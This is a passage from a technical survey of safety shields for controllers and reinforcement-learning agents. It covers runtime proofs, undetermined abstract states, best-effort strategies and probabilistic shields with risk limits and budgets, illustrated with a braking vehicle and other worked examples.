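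The estimates were usually good enough. On the car's own computer, the calculation exceeded a 25-millisecond limit in at most 0.03% of cases and a 10-millisecond limit in at most 1.61%. On a laptop running the simulator, it exceeded the 25-millisecond limit in up to 2.83% of cases. Neither computer had an operating system designed to guarantee timing. On the car at 1 metre per second, the longest calculation in a run averaged 31.6 milliseconds, which is over the 25-millisecond limit but within the 50 milliseconds between commands.

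Collisions were a bigger problem than deadlines. Musau and colleagues ran three controllers in simulation at various speeds, with and without obstacles. Each controller completed 60 one-minute runs alone and another 60 with the fallback available. Adding up their results gives these totals:

| Controller | Runs with a collision, alone | Runs with a collision, with the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 | 0 |
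| Neural network using camera images | 41 | 12 |
| Steers toward the largest gap | 6 | 10 |

The fallback eliminated the path follower's collisions, but the gap-seeking controller collided more often when the fallback was used. All 10 of those collisions happened in the slowest runs with the fewest cars.

Nobody had verified the fallback, which was a slower version of the gap-seeking controller. The runtime check showed only that the car wouldn't collide within a second if it continued with its current command, so it can approve a command that leaves the car where the fallback can't avoid a crash. In later experiments, Musau and colleagues eliminated the remaining collisions by having the check look much further ahead, but the fallback was then in control much more of the time.

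Uncertainty about the car's dynamics also makes safety harder to prove at runtime. With exact parameters, the neural network controlled the car 80% of the time. This fell to 45% when the algorithm allowed for 30% errors in the parameters, because the boxes were larger and touched obstacles more often.

### Whether missed deadlines undo the benefit

Jäger and colleagues object that runtime proofs are a poor fit for small embedded computers, because limited processing power and short control periods make it hard to guarantee that a reachability calculation will finish in time. If it doesn't, they say, the safety check is compromised. Their own module instead looks up regions computed in advance.

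Black-Box Simplex answers the objection convincingly where safety is concerned, because a late proof can't harm a system that already has a proven plan for the next step. The objection still applies to designs that have no such plan, or whose default is only assumed to be safe, as on the racing cars. It also applies if the late calculation delays the default itself, which could happen if a proof occupies the only processor and prevents the shield from sending the next command of its stored plan. Mehmood and colleagues suggest a time limit on the calculations and separate hardware for the unverified controllers. The part that enforces the limit and sends the default still needs a guaranteed response time.

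The objection is stronger for performance, and how strong depends on the default. If every proof is late, Black-Box Simplex follows its stored plan to the end, so the braking vehicle stops and stays there. A shield that falls back on the must-winning region still permits 50 of the 54 safe moves. On slow hardware, it therefore makes sense to compute a region in advance for ordinary situations and use runtime proofs only to extend it.

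Engineers can also limit how long the proof takes. Lübke and Schupp (2021), in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, modified a real-time reachability algorithm so that one setting determines both its precision and an upper bound on its running time. The shield can then choose the highest precision at which the proof is certain to finish before the deadline. On a small Infineon microprocessor, the lowest bound was 32.861 milliseconds. That would fit within the 50-millisecond control period of the delivery robot that Jäger and colleagues studied, but a controller that acts every 10 milliseconds would have to use its default while the proof runs in the background.

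## When the current state is itself undetermined

A shield can keep the agent out of an undetermined successor state because the current state has a proven safe action. If the current state is itself undetermined, the shield may have no such action. The soundness proofs for blocking, the fallback controller and the deadline rule all require the current state to be proven winning, so none of them applies in this case.

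A system can end up in an undetermined state in several ways:

- The run starts there. An operator may switch the shield on while the vehicle is already moving, or a simulator may begin each training episode in a random state.
- A disturbance exceeds the modelled bound. If the vehicle brakes from distance 4 at speed 3, it should arrive at distance 2 with speed 2, which is proven winning. If it slides one unit too far, it arrives at distance 1, in the undetermined pair {0,1} at speed 2.
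- The specification or the model changes during operation. A robot may discover an obstacle, or an engineer may correct the braking distance, and the old verdicts lapse.
- An earlier rule allowed the move, as a shield that counts undetermined states as safe does by design.

A run can even leave the region that the analysis covered, as the bouncing ball in *Uppaal Coshy* can leave its grid.

### Why blocking has no meaning here

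Blocking permits only actions whose results all lie in the must-winning region. From distance 1 at speed 2, slowing to speed 1 meets this condition. A shield that measures the exact distance can take this action, and the same calculation proves that the state is winning. From distance 3 at speed 3, even slowing down leads to another undetermined state, so blocking forbids every action while the vehicle keeps moving.

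Some programs can avoid this problem by halting. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) points out that earlier methods for enforcing rules at runtime could stop a program, suppress its actions or hold them back until they were known to be safe. But a shield for a reactive system has to produce an output at every step without knowing the future inputs, and even doing nothing is an output that can be wrong.

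Without new information, no response is provably sound. De Alfaro and colleagues showed that an undetermined state is compatible with a more detailed game that the environment wins. Every response by the shield fails in that game, and a guarantee based on the abstraction alone would have to cover it.

A response may still be safe, as braking is from the undetermined group {4,…,7} at speed 3, but the shield cannot prove this from the abstraction alone. It needs something more, such as an exact measurement, a finer grouping or a fallback controller whose recoverable region contains the state.

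### Non-losing strategies

A shield without such information can at least avoid actions that are certain to lose. *When not losing is better than winning* (Grumberg, Lange and colleagues, 2007) develops this idea for model checking, which determines whether a formula is true of a system. In the paper's game, a verifier tries to show the formula is true and a refuter tries to show it is false. Each position combines a state with part of the formula.

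Some moves in an abstract model certainly exist in the real system, while others only might. A player can win a play only if every move they make is one that certainly exists. A play can also end at a basic fact whose truth the abstraction leaves open. Any play that neither player wins is a tie. A non-losing strategy guarantees its player a win or a tie, whatever the opponent does.

Grumberg and colleagues proved that a player has a non-losing strategy exactly when the opponent has no winning strategy. At least one player therefore always has a non-losing strategy, and in an undetermined position both do. To find a player's non-losing strategy, a solver restricts the opponent to moves that are certain to exist, counts open facts in the player's favour, and solves the resulting ordinary game. Any winning strategy for the player in that game is a non-losing strategy in the original.

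For a safety game, the may computation likewise finds an action for every may-winning abstract state that keeps at least one of its concrete states inside the may-winning region. A controller that takes these actions stays in that region forever in the abstract game, but a real run can leave it, because an action that works for one concrete state can fail for another.

### Braking from an undetermined state

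Suppose the vehicle's shield receives only the abstract state, and the vehicle is at distances {2,3} with speed 3. The agent can choose speed 2 or 3:

| Chosen speed | If the distance is 3 | If the distance is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | distance 0 at speed 3, where a crash is unavoidable | immediate crash |
| 2 | distance 1 at speed 2, where the vehicle can still stop | distance 0 at speed 2, where a crash is unavoidable |

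Speed 3 loses from both distance 2 and distance 3, so braking is the only move not certain to lose. The next abstract state is {0,1} at speed 2, where slowing to speed 1 is again the only such move. A vehicle that started at distance 3 stops at the wall, while one that started at distance 2 hits it on its second move. The shield takes the same actions in both cases, and although they are the best available, it cannot guarantee that they will prevent a crash.

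A non-losing strategy isn't always this good. With the distances grouped in fours, holding speed 3 counts as non-losing in {0,…,3} at speed 3. From distance 3 this action leads to distance 0, which is in the same group, so in the abstract game the vehicle can hold speed 3 forever. A real vehicle at distance 3 would crash on its second move, although braking would have saved it.

### Choosing among moves that might work

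A shield therefore needs a way to compare non-losing moves. *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States* (Faella, 2008) compares strategies by dominance. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well from every state against every behaviour of the environment, and better in at least one case. A strategy that no other dominates is called admissible. On the concrete distances, braking dominates holding speed 3 because it saves the vehicle at distance 3 and does no worse at every other distance.

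Faella proved that a strategy is admissible exactly when it meets two conditions. It must win wherever the controller can force a win. Wherever the controller can't, it must keep a win possible with the environment's help, as long as such a win exists. A solver can compute a strategy of this kind in three steps:

1. Find the winning states and a winning strategy for them.
2. In the winning states, delete all the controller's moves that this strategy doesn't use.
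3. Let the controller make the environment's moves as well, and find a strategy that wins this easier game.

The procedure works for safety games and takes about as long as solving the game in the ordinary way. *Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (2017) adds that, for simple safety objectives, admissibility can be judged one move at a time, so a shield doesn't have to compare whole strategies.

Playing on from a losing state is worthwhile because the environment is often more hostile in the model than in reality. If the valve of the water tank has just opened at 94 litres, the state is losing in the model because 2 litres could flow in every second. But if only 1 litre flows in per second, the level is 97 litres when the valve may close again, and the shield can prevent a violation by closing it at that point.

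Admissibility doesn't measure how likely the environment is to help. Faella gives an example in which every strategy is admissible, but only one achieves the best possible chance of success, one half, against an environment that moves at random. Maximising that chance everywhere is also a poor rule, because it can select a strategy that is certain to win only against random moves when another would guarantee a win. Faella suggests forcing a win where possible and considering the chances only elsewhere. Neither rule helps the braking vehicle at distance 2, because the environment has no moves with which to cooperate.

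### Shields that limit how long they deviate

Two established types of shield also handle what follows a bad action, but they start from a winning state. They mainly address how soon the system can follow its own plan again.

Bloem and colleagues introduced k-stabilizing shields for hardware designs. When the design's output would take the system out of the winning region, the shield replaces that output and may deviate from the design for at most k consecutive steps, including the first. If the design makes a second mistake during this period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces safety but no longer limits its deviations.

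One test used traffic lights at a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The two lights must never be green together, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other. The tool produced a shield with k = 1 in a fraction of a second. Bloem and colleagues then planted two rare faults in a controller. In a 15-step run, the shield changed the output for one step per fault.

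Another experiment used nine sets of properties for a bus arbiter, which controls access to a shared connection on a chip. Three sets needed k = 1 and three needed k = 2, and the slowest of these six took 242 seconds. The tool found no answer for the other three within an hour.

For some specifications, no finite k exists. Suppose a design must choose one of two behaviours at the start and keep to it forever. If its first output fits neither, the shield has to choose for it. If the design then follows the other behaviour, the shield must override it at every step, even though the design has made only one mistake.

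*Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem for a drone that flies between waypoints. The drone must leave a restricted zone within two steps. If its planner tells it to stay longer, the shield sends it out, but the planner keeps issuing commands as if the drone were still inside. The next waypoint may then be out of reach, so the shield has to intervene again, and the drone may never get back to where the plan assumes it is.

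An admissible shield guarantees recovery in the fewest possible steps wherever it can guarantee recovery in a finite number of steps. Where it can't, it chooses corrections that allow the fastest recovery if the planner cooperates, for example by telling the drone to wait where the planner believes it is. It can also handle new mistakes during recovery while still minimising deviations.

Humphrey and colleagues first solve a safety game, and then use Faella's procedure inside its winning region to end deviations. The shield therefore relies on cooperation for recovery but never for safety. They tested the method on three maps with different combinations of six safety properties:

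| Waypoints | Combinations tested | Fewest steps to recover with cooperation | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 3 to 4 | 0.5 to 17 s |
| 15 | 10 | 5 to 7 | 12 to 690 s |
| 31 | 4 | 6 | 122 to 238 s |

No test combined all six properties. The recovery times are best cases, and the experiments did not measure how often a real operator and planner would cooperate.

Neither type of shield can guarantee safety once the system is in a losing state. Bloem and colleagues give an example of a state in which the next input alone determines whether a violation follows. The shield can change outputs but not inputs, so it has to act one step earlier. If the must-winning region replaces the full winning region, both types still enforce safety for runs that start inside it, but they guarantee nothing for runs that start in an undetermined state. To respond there, a shield would have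 to apply Faella's procedure to safety itself, and the result would depend on cooperation.

### Refining while acting

The deadline rule relies on a default that is proven safe, and an undetermined current state may not have one. The shield can still choose a best-effort action and continue the analysis while the system carries out that action. If the analysis proves a strategy safe, the shield follows it from then on. If the analysis shows that the state is losing, the shield can't undo the danger but can raise an alarm.

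Non-losing strategies also help decide which abstract states to refine. In a tie, Grumberg and colleagues let both players follow their non-losing strategies and examine the resulting play for a cause of the tie. They then split abstract states to remove that cause and leave unchanged the parts where one side already has a proven win.

The urgency of refinement depends on the available moves. At {2,3} with speed 3, the vehicle should brake whatever the result of the analysis, so the shield can brake first and refine afterwards. At {0,…,3} with speed 3 under the coarse grouping, two moves are non-losing, so the shield benefits from examining the concrete distances before choosing.

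A shield can also narrow down the current state by remembering where the system came from. Suppose the vehicle's distance is in {4,…,7} at speed 3 and it slows to speed 2, so that its distance is now between 2 and 5. If the next reading is {4,…,7}, the new abstract state is must-winning. If the reading is {0,…,3}, the abstract state is undetermined, but the distance can only be 2 or 3, and the vehicle can stop safely from both. The shield can therefore use the history to establish that the vehicle is safe, without splitting an abstract state or measuring the exact distance.

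### Stopping or waiting

If a system can stand still indefinitely without breaking its specification, waiting is a proven safe action and gives the shield as much time as it needs. In the traffic light example, suppose a restart erases the controller's record of which road had the green light. Turning both lights red is legal whatever the previous lights were, and it leaves the system in a known state, so the shield doesn't need the lost record.

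The system can't always wait. One rule forbids the drone to stay in the restricted zone for more than two steps, and another forbids it to stay where its communication link is weak. Even when standing still is safe, the system may be unable to stop in time, like the vehicle at distance 2 with speed 3. The engineer therefore has to prove that the system stays safe throughout the stopping manoeuvre.

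### Keeping runs out of undetermined states

A shield has few options once it is in an undetermined state, so it is better to prepare beforehand for the events that could lead there. To prepare for unexpected disturbances, it can favour states that tolerate more of them. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017), in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, treat disturbances as rare events that neither player controls. A strategy is k-resilient from a state if it wins every play with fewer than k disturbances. The resilience of a state is the highest value that any strategy achieves there. A losing state has resilience 0, and a state from which the controller can guarantee a win only if no disturbance occurs has resilience 1.

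Suppose a disturbance makes a moving vehicle slide one unit too far. At speed 3, distance 3 has resilience 1, because a single slide during braking causes a crash. Distance 4 has resilience 2. From distance 5 no number of disturbances can cause a crash, because the vehicle can slide at most twice before it stops. All three states are winning, but a shield designed to handle some sliding should favor actions that bring the agent to speed 3 only at distance 5 or more.

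Earlier work had solved this problem for safety games, and Neider and colleagues extended the solution to many other objectives with only a polynomial increase in computing time. If the abstraction is unfinished, a shield can count how many disturbances it takes to push the system out of the must-winning region, which gives a lower bound on the true resilience. Neider and colleagues also ask whether a lucky disturbance could rescue a losing play, but leave the question open.

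When the specification changes, the old proof may still protect the system for a while. In the dynamic shields of Corsi and colleagues, a robot's sensors cover a square around it, and the shield keeps the robot inside that square. As the robot moves, its sensors cover a new square, and a newly detected obstacle may leave the shield for that square with no safe action at the robot's position. The robot then keeps the old shield until a new one has a safe action there. This is safe because the old shield keeps the robot inside the old square, where all the obstacles are known.

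Corsi and colleagues proved that the robot always has a safe action under this rule, provided that the obstacles don't move. They report a safety rate of 100% in experiments with 70 random navigation tasks for each of three grids, although the robot sometimes got stuck. If an obstacle can move into the old square, the old proof no longer applies and the robot may be in an undetermined state.

The starting state is the easiest cause to eliminate, because an engineer can check before deployment that every possible start lies in the must-winning region or in the recoverable region of a fallback controller. Corsi and colleagues include such a check in their method, which reports a failure if the first shield doesn't cover the robot's position.

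The braking vehicle passes the check if it may start at any distance with speed 0 or 1. If it may also start at speed 2, the check fails because of the pair of distances {0,1}. Splitting that pair once shows that only distance 0 is losing, so the engineer can forbid starting there at speed 2 and still permit distance 1. The list of possible starts must also include restarts after a power failure or a software crash, since the vehicle may be moving when the shield comes back on.

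## Undetermined verdicts when safety is a probability

The guarantees so far have been absolute, meaning that from a winning state the controller can avoid a violation forever. In some systems, almost no states are winning. Suppose the vehicle's brakes sometimes fail to grip, leaving its speed unchanged when it tries to slow down. A long enough run of failures can then cause a crash from any distance, so every state in which the vehicle is moving is losing, and a shield that allows no risk would prevent it from ever starting.

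Engineers can instead set a limit on the probability of a violation. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). In each state the agent chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state.

If the designer knows these probabilities exactly, an algorithm can compute the lowest achievable risk from each state, and every state gets a definite verdict. Often the designer knows only a range for each probability, which an interval MDP represents with a lower and an upper limit. A robust MDP is more general and gives a set of possible distributions for each state and action. The analysis then adds an adversary that picks one distribution from the set, much as the environment picks a move in a safety game.

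### Bounds on either side of the limit

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields from two bounds on the probability of staying safe. Let 𝒫(s, a) be the set of distributions that the model allows for action a in state s. Let Lₖ(s) and Uₖ(s) be the lower and upper bounds on the best achievable probability of staying safe for k steps. Both are 0 in unsafe states. In safe states, L₀ = U₀ = 1, and for larger k

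Lₖ(s) = max over actions a of [ min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · Lₖ₋₁(s′) ]

Uₖ(s) = max over actions a of [ max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · Uₖ₋₁(s′) ]

where the sums run over all next states s′. The lower bound settles the open probabilities against the controller, as the must operator does with open details. The upper bound settles them in its favour, like the may operator.

Suppose the specification requires the system to stay safe with probability at least c. A state s is acceptable if the lower bound on this probability, L(s), is at least c, and too risky if the upper bound, U(s), is below c. If L(s) < c ≤ U(s), the state is undetermined.

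Take the vehicle at distance 1 with speed 2, and suppose braking fails with a probability between 5% and 15%. The vehicle must brake successfully twice, once to reach distance 0 at speed 1 and once more to stop there. Any failure causes a crash, and so does any other move. The lower bound is 0.85 at distance 0 and 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 at distance 1. The upper bound at distance 1 is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. If the vehicle must stay safe with a probability of at least 80%, a narrower interval can change the verdict either way:

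| Probability that braking fails | Probability of staying safe | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 72.25% to 90.25% | undetermined |
| 5% to 10% | 81% to 90.25% | acceptable |
| 12% to 15% | 72.25% to 77.44% | too risky |

Splitting an abstract state narrows its interval only if the interval is wide because the state groups concrete states that behave differently. If the interval is wide because there is too little data, the engineer needs more tests. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, about 740 braking tests are enough to estimate the failure rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, and about 2,950 are enough to estimate it to within 2.5 points.

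### Why a limit on each action does not limit the total

Brorholt and colleagues call a shield robust if it uses the worst-case bound on risk and optimistic if it uses the best-case bound. In their example, an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. The robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it, so the two are probabilistic versions of blocking and allowing undetermined states.

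If the true probabilities lie in the intervals, each action that meets the robust shield's limit leaves the agent some way to keep its future risk within that limit. This guarantee is weaker than a limit on the risk of the whole run, because the shield does not count risks the agent has already taken. The agent can therefore take the full allowed risk in one step and again in the next.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the total risk when the agent perceives its state correctly. If the shield permits only actions with a risk of at most λ, assuming the safest behaviour afterwards, the total risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. For λ = 5%, this bound is 40% after 10 steps and 99% after 100. The proof also assumes that the shield always has an action to permit, but with a fixed limit the agent can reach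 a state where every action is too risky.

A relative threshold avoids this deadlock by comparing each action with the safest one available, as the shields of Tappler and colleagues do. The safest action always passes, even if it is very dangerous, which is why Scarbro and colleagues say that such shields give no global guarantee.

The best available probability of staying safe can also fall during a run. Suppose a shield permits any action that keeps at least 90% of that probability. An agent that starts at 100% may move to a state where the best is 90%, then to one where it is 81%, and so on. After ten such moves the best is about 35%, although the shield permitted every move.

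Brorholt and colleagues combine the two rules. Their shield normally applies a fixed limit of 5%. If no action meets it, the shield permits every action within 1 percentage point of the safest. The agent always has a permitted action, but the 5% limit doesn't apply while the fallback rule is in use.

A short lookahead can also hide risk. In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. The trained agent's chance of a violation was 40.1% with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, and 0% with 100 steps or more.

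### A risk budget for the whole run

A shield can limit the total risk if it keeps an account of it. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a budget at the start, equal to the permitted probability of a violation. At each step the agent chooses an action, possibly at random, and also decides how much budget it would have in each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if two conditions hold:

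- Each next state receives at least the risk that the agent cannot avoid there in the worst case.
- The expected next budget, under the worst distribution in the model, is no larger than the current budget.

Suppose the vehicle at distance 1 with speed 2 has a budget of 20%, and braking fails at most 10% of the time. A crash state needs a budget of 100%, because the violation has already happened. If v is the budget for distance 0 at speed 1, the shield requires 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v ≤ 0.2, so v can be at most 11.1%. The worst-case risk at distance 0 is 10%, which is within that limit. If braking may fail 15% of the time, v can be at most 5.9%, but the worst-case risk rises to 15%. No division of the budget works in that case, so the shield cannot accept the original state.

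Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield accepts keeps the total risk within the limit, whatever distributions the adversary picks. If the worst-case risks are exact, shielding loses no reward compared with the best policy that is safe for the whole robust MDP. The safety proof also holds for cruder risk estimates, provided that another round of the recursion would not increase any of them. This condition rules out the results of an unfinished must computation, which would underestimate the risk.

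The shield can run on a safety abstraction, which merges states that differ only in details irrelevant to safety. In a version of Pacman where the agent collects coins while avoiding a ghost, there are up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins, but these don't affect safety, so the shield needs only 4,624 abstract states. Because merged states have the same safety-relevant transition probabilities, this abstraction creates no undetermined verdicts. The imprecision in these experiments comes from sampling.

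The method samples every action repeatedly in a simulator and computes a confidence interval for each transition probability. The chances of error add up across transitions, so for an overall confidence of 95% with 1,000 uncertain transitions, each interval can have at most a 0.005% chance of being wrong. Sampling alone can't show that a transition is impossible, so the designer must know which transitions exist, or know a minimum probability for any that do.

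Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on six tasks with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. With too few samples, the intervals in one version of Pacman were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more samples, the reward approached that of a shield given the exact probabilities. The robust shields met the required safety level throughout, while shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed it at small and moderate sample sizes. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, which is too few to confirm a limit such as Pacman's 5%, so the main support for the robust shield is the proof.

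The 5% risk limit applies to each run, while the 95% confidence applies to the data. If the data happen to be misleading, the guarantee fails for every run that uses the shield, and more runs won't average this error out.

### Intervals over a continuous state space

Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, learn a system's one-step motion from data and divide its continuous state space into cells. Each probability interval is wide enough to cover learning errors from limited data, random disturbances and differences between points in the same cell.

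The algorithm starts by permitting every action. It then computes the highest risk any sequence of permitted actions could produce, removes actions whose risk reaches the 5% limit, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. If the remaining risk at a state is below 5%, the agent can choose freely among the permitted actions from there on. In states where no action is below the limit, the shield keeps the safest one but gives no safety guarantee.

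Reed and Lahijanian applied the method to a simulated satellite that must not run low on power or spin its reaction wheels too fast. They used 125,000 data points for each mode of operation and 51,450 abstract states, and building the model took 17 hours. The shield could guarantee safety for the next two steps from 59.6% of the states and could not verify it from another 20.4%. The algorithm computes only the worst-case probability of staying safe, so the unverified states may include both undetermined states and states that are too risky.

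In a test with 1,000 satellites acting at random for up to ten orbits, every satellite failed without the shield and none failed with it. But when Reed and Lahijanian required safety over an unlimited time, the algorithm found no safe action. They suspect this is because the model's six variables give the speed of the reaction wheels but not their direction. The guarantee has no separate confidence level, because the intervals already include the probability of a learning error. It assumes that disturbances are bounded and that there is a known limit on how irregular the motion can be.

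An algorithm that searches through many sets and checks them on the same data may also choose one that looks safe only because of chance patterns in that data. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, therefore use separate data to find a safe set and to check it. They look for a probabilistic controlled invariant set, meaning that an agent starting inside the set can stay there for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. To get a lower bound on that probability, they fit a linear model to known features of the states and actions and subtract a margin for estimation error.

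If a candidate set passes the test on fresh data, the certificate has a chosen confidence η, meaning the test approves a set without the required property with probability at most 1 − η. Each later enlargement of the set needs fresh data and brings its own chance of error. At 95% confidence per test, the chance of at least one wrong approval can reach 40% over ten updates. The risk during operation also adds up. A set with N = 1 and ε = 1% guarantees only a 37% chance of staying inside for 100 steps.

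Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. For each of two learning algorithms, they ran 30 training runs with the shield and 30 without it. With both algorithms, all 30 shielded runs were free of violations, compared with 9 of the 30 unshielded runs. With the shield, the number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 for one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 for the other. The experiments used a hand-tuned margin instead of the one the theory requires, so they show that the design can work but don't test the stated confidence.

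### When the agent has to collect the data itself

Without a simulator that can start in any state, the agent must collect the data while it learns, and a robust shield, like any blocking shield, limits which data it can collect. Brorholt and colleagues observe that their shield can't distinguish actions known to be risky from actions whose estimates are too coarse to judge. Comparing both bounds would separate them. They chose a simpler remedy, letting the agent take a random action on 5% of its steps without the shield's protection.

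The cost of wide intervals is clear in a task where the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well:

| Shield | Average reward | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Exact probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Narrower intervals without a statistical guarantee | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Intervals with 90% confidence | −2.56 | 0.0% |

A robust shield doesn't always produce the safest agent. In an aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early and collected most of its data there. The intervals along that route became narrow, so the route looked safer than unexplored alternatives, and the shield kept the agent on it. The trained agent had an 8.3% chance of a violation, above the 5% limit. The shield could seldom apply that limit because it mostly used its fallback rule.

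### When the unknown is what the agent will do

Even if the model is exact, a shield may be unable to tell whether an action is acceptable, because it doesn't know what the agent will do later. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent passes through three states in order. The last state carries an unavoidable 10% risk of failure. In each of the first two, the agent can take a safe action or one that adds a 10% risk of immediate failure. The total risk is 10% with no risky action, 19% with one and 27.1% with two. If the limit is 20%, the agent may take either risky action but not both.

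Suppose the agent tosses a coin in the first state to decide whether to take the risky action. If it is careful afterwards, the total risk is 14.5%. If it takes the risky action in the second state, the total risk is 23.05%. The limit lies between these values, as it does between the two bounds of an undetermined state.

The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent will be as careful as possible later on and in every branch that the current run didn't take, so it permits the coin toss. Their pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour in those places, so it blocks the toss. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it permits some policies that exceed the risk limit. The pessimistic shield always keeps the risk within the limit, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a shield that allows no avoidable risk.

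This pessimism about the agent's future choices differs from a robust shield's pessimism about transition probabilities. More data can narrow the model's probability intervals, but they can't reveal a choice the agent has yet to make. Reed and Lahijanian's shield combines both kinds of pessimism by assuming the worst distribution in each interval and the most dangerous permitted action at every step.

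Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with some safe policy. Suppose the agent is sent to room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. Each room has a safe action and a dangerous one that leads to certain failure. If the limit is 50%, a safe policy can take the dangerous action in one room but not both. When the agent chooses the dangerous action in room 1, the shield has no information about what it would have done in room 2. If the shield blocks the action, it may interfere with a safe policy. If it permits the action in both rooms, an agent that takes it in both is certain to fail.

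A shield can still permit the dangerous action in one room and block it in the other. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if permitting any other policy would make it unsafe. An MDP can have many saturated shields, none of which permits all the safe policies.

One online shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. After each episode, it considers the choices the agent proposed, one at a time, and permits each one if the riskiest policy then possible would stay within the risk limit. The order matters because an early addition can leave too little of the allowed risk for a more useful one.

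The shield must also wait until the episode ends before it applies an addition. If it updated immediately in the two-room example, it would add the dangerous action in whichever room the run reached. Each addition is safe by itself, but an agent that always proposes the dangerous action would fail in every run. This problem doesn't arise in an ordinary safety game, where a shield can use a new proof at once.

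Heck and colleagues compared the online shield with a relative threshold, which permits any action whose risk exceeds the lowest available by no more than a fixed amount. The agents in this table pursued reward without regard to safety:

| Task | Risk limit | No avoidable risk: actions permitted | Relative threshold: actions permitted (risk) | Online shield: actions permitted (risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
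| Slippery corridor | 20% | 2.0% | 73.5% (12.5%) | 93.6% (12.5%) |
| Power management | 5% | 77.1% | 100% (47.9%) | 83.9% (4.7%) |
| Drone delivery | 20% | 20.7% | 100% (24.0%) | 53.8% (16.0%) |
| Larger drone delivery | 20% | 16.0% | 91.5% (13.9%) | 73.3% (19.7%) |

The relative threshold broke the limit in two of the four tasks, and in the power-management task it had no effect on the agent's risk. In the larger delivery task, it met the limit and permitted more than the online shield. The online shield gained almost nothing when the drone acted at random, probably because a random agent rarely repeats a history. The online shield answered at least 700 queries per second in all four tasks.

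The risk budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids the impossibility result by requiring more information from the agent. In the two-room example, the agent must divide its 50% budget before it learns which room it will enter. It can assign 100% to room 1 and 0% to room 2, or the reverse, but not 100% to both. The agent can then follow either safe policy, because it has committed in advance to what it would do in the room it doesn't enter.
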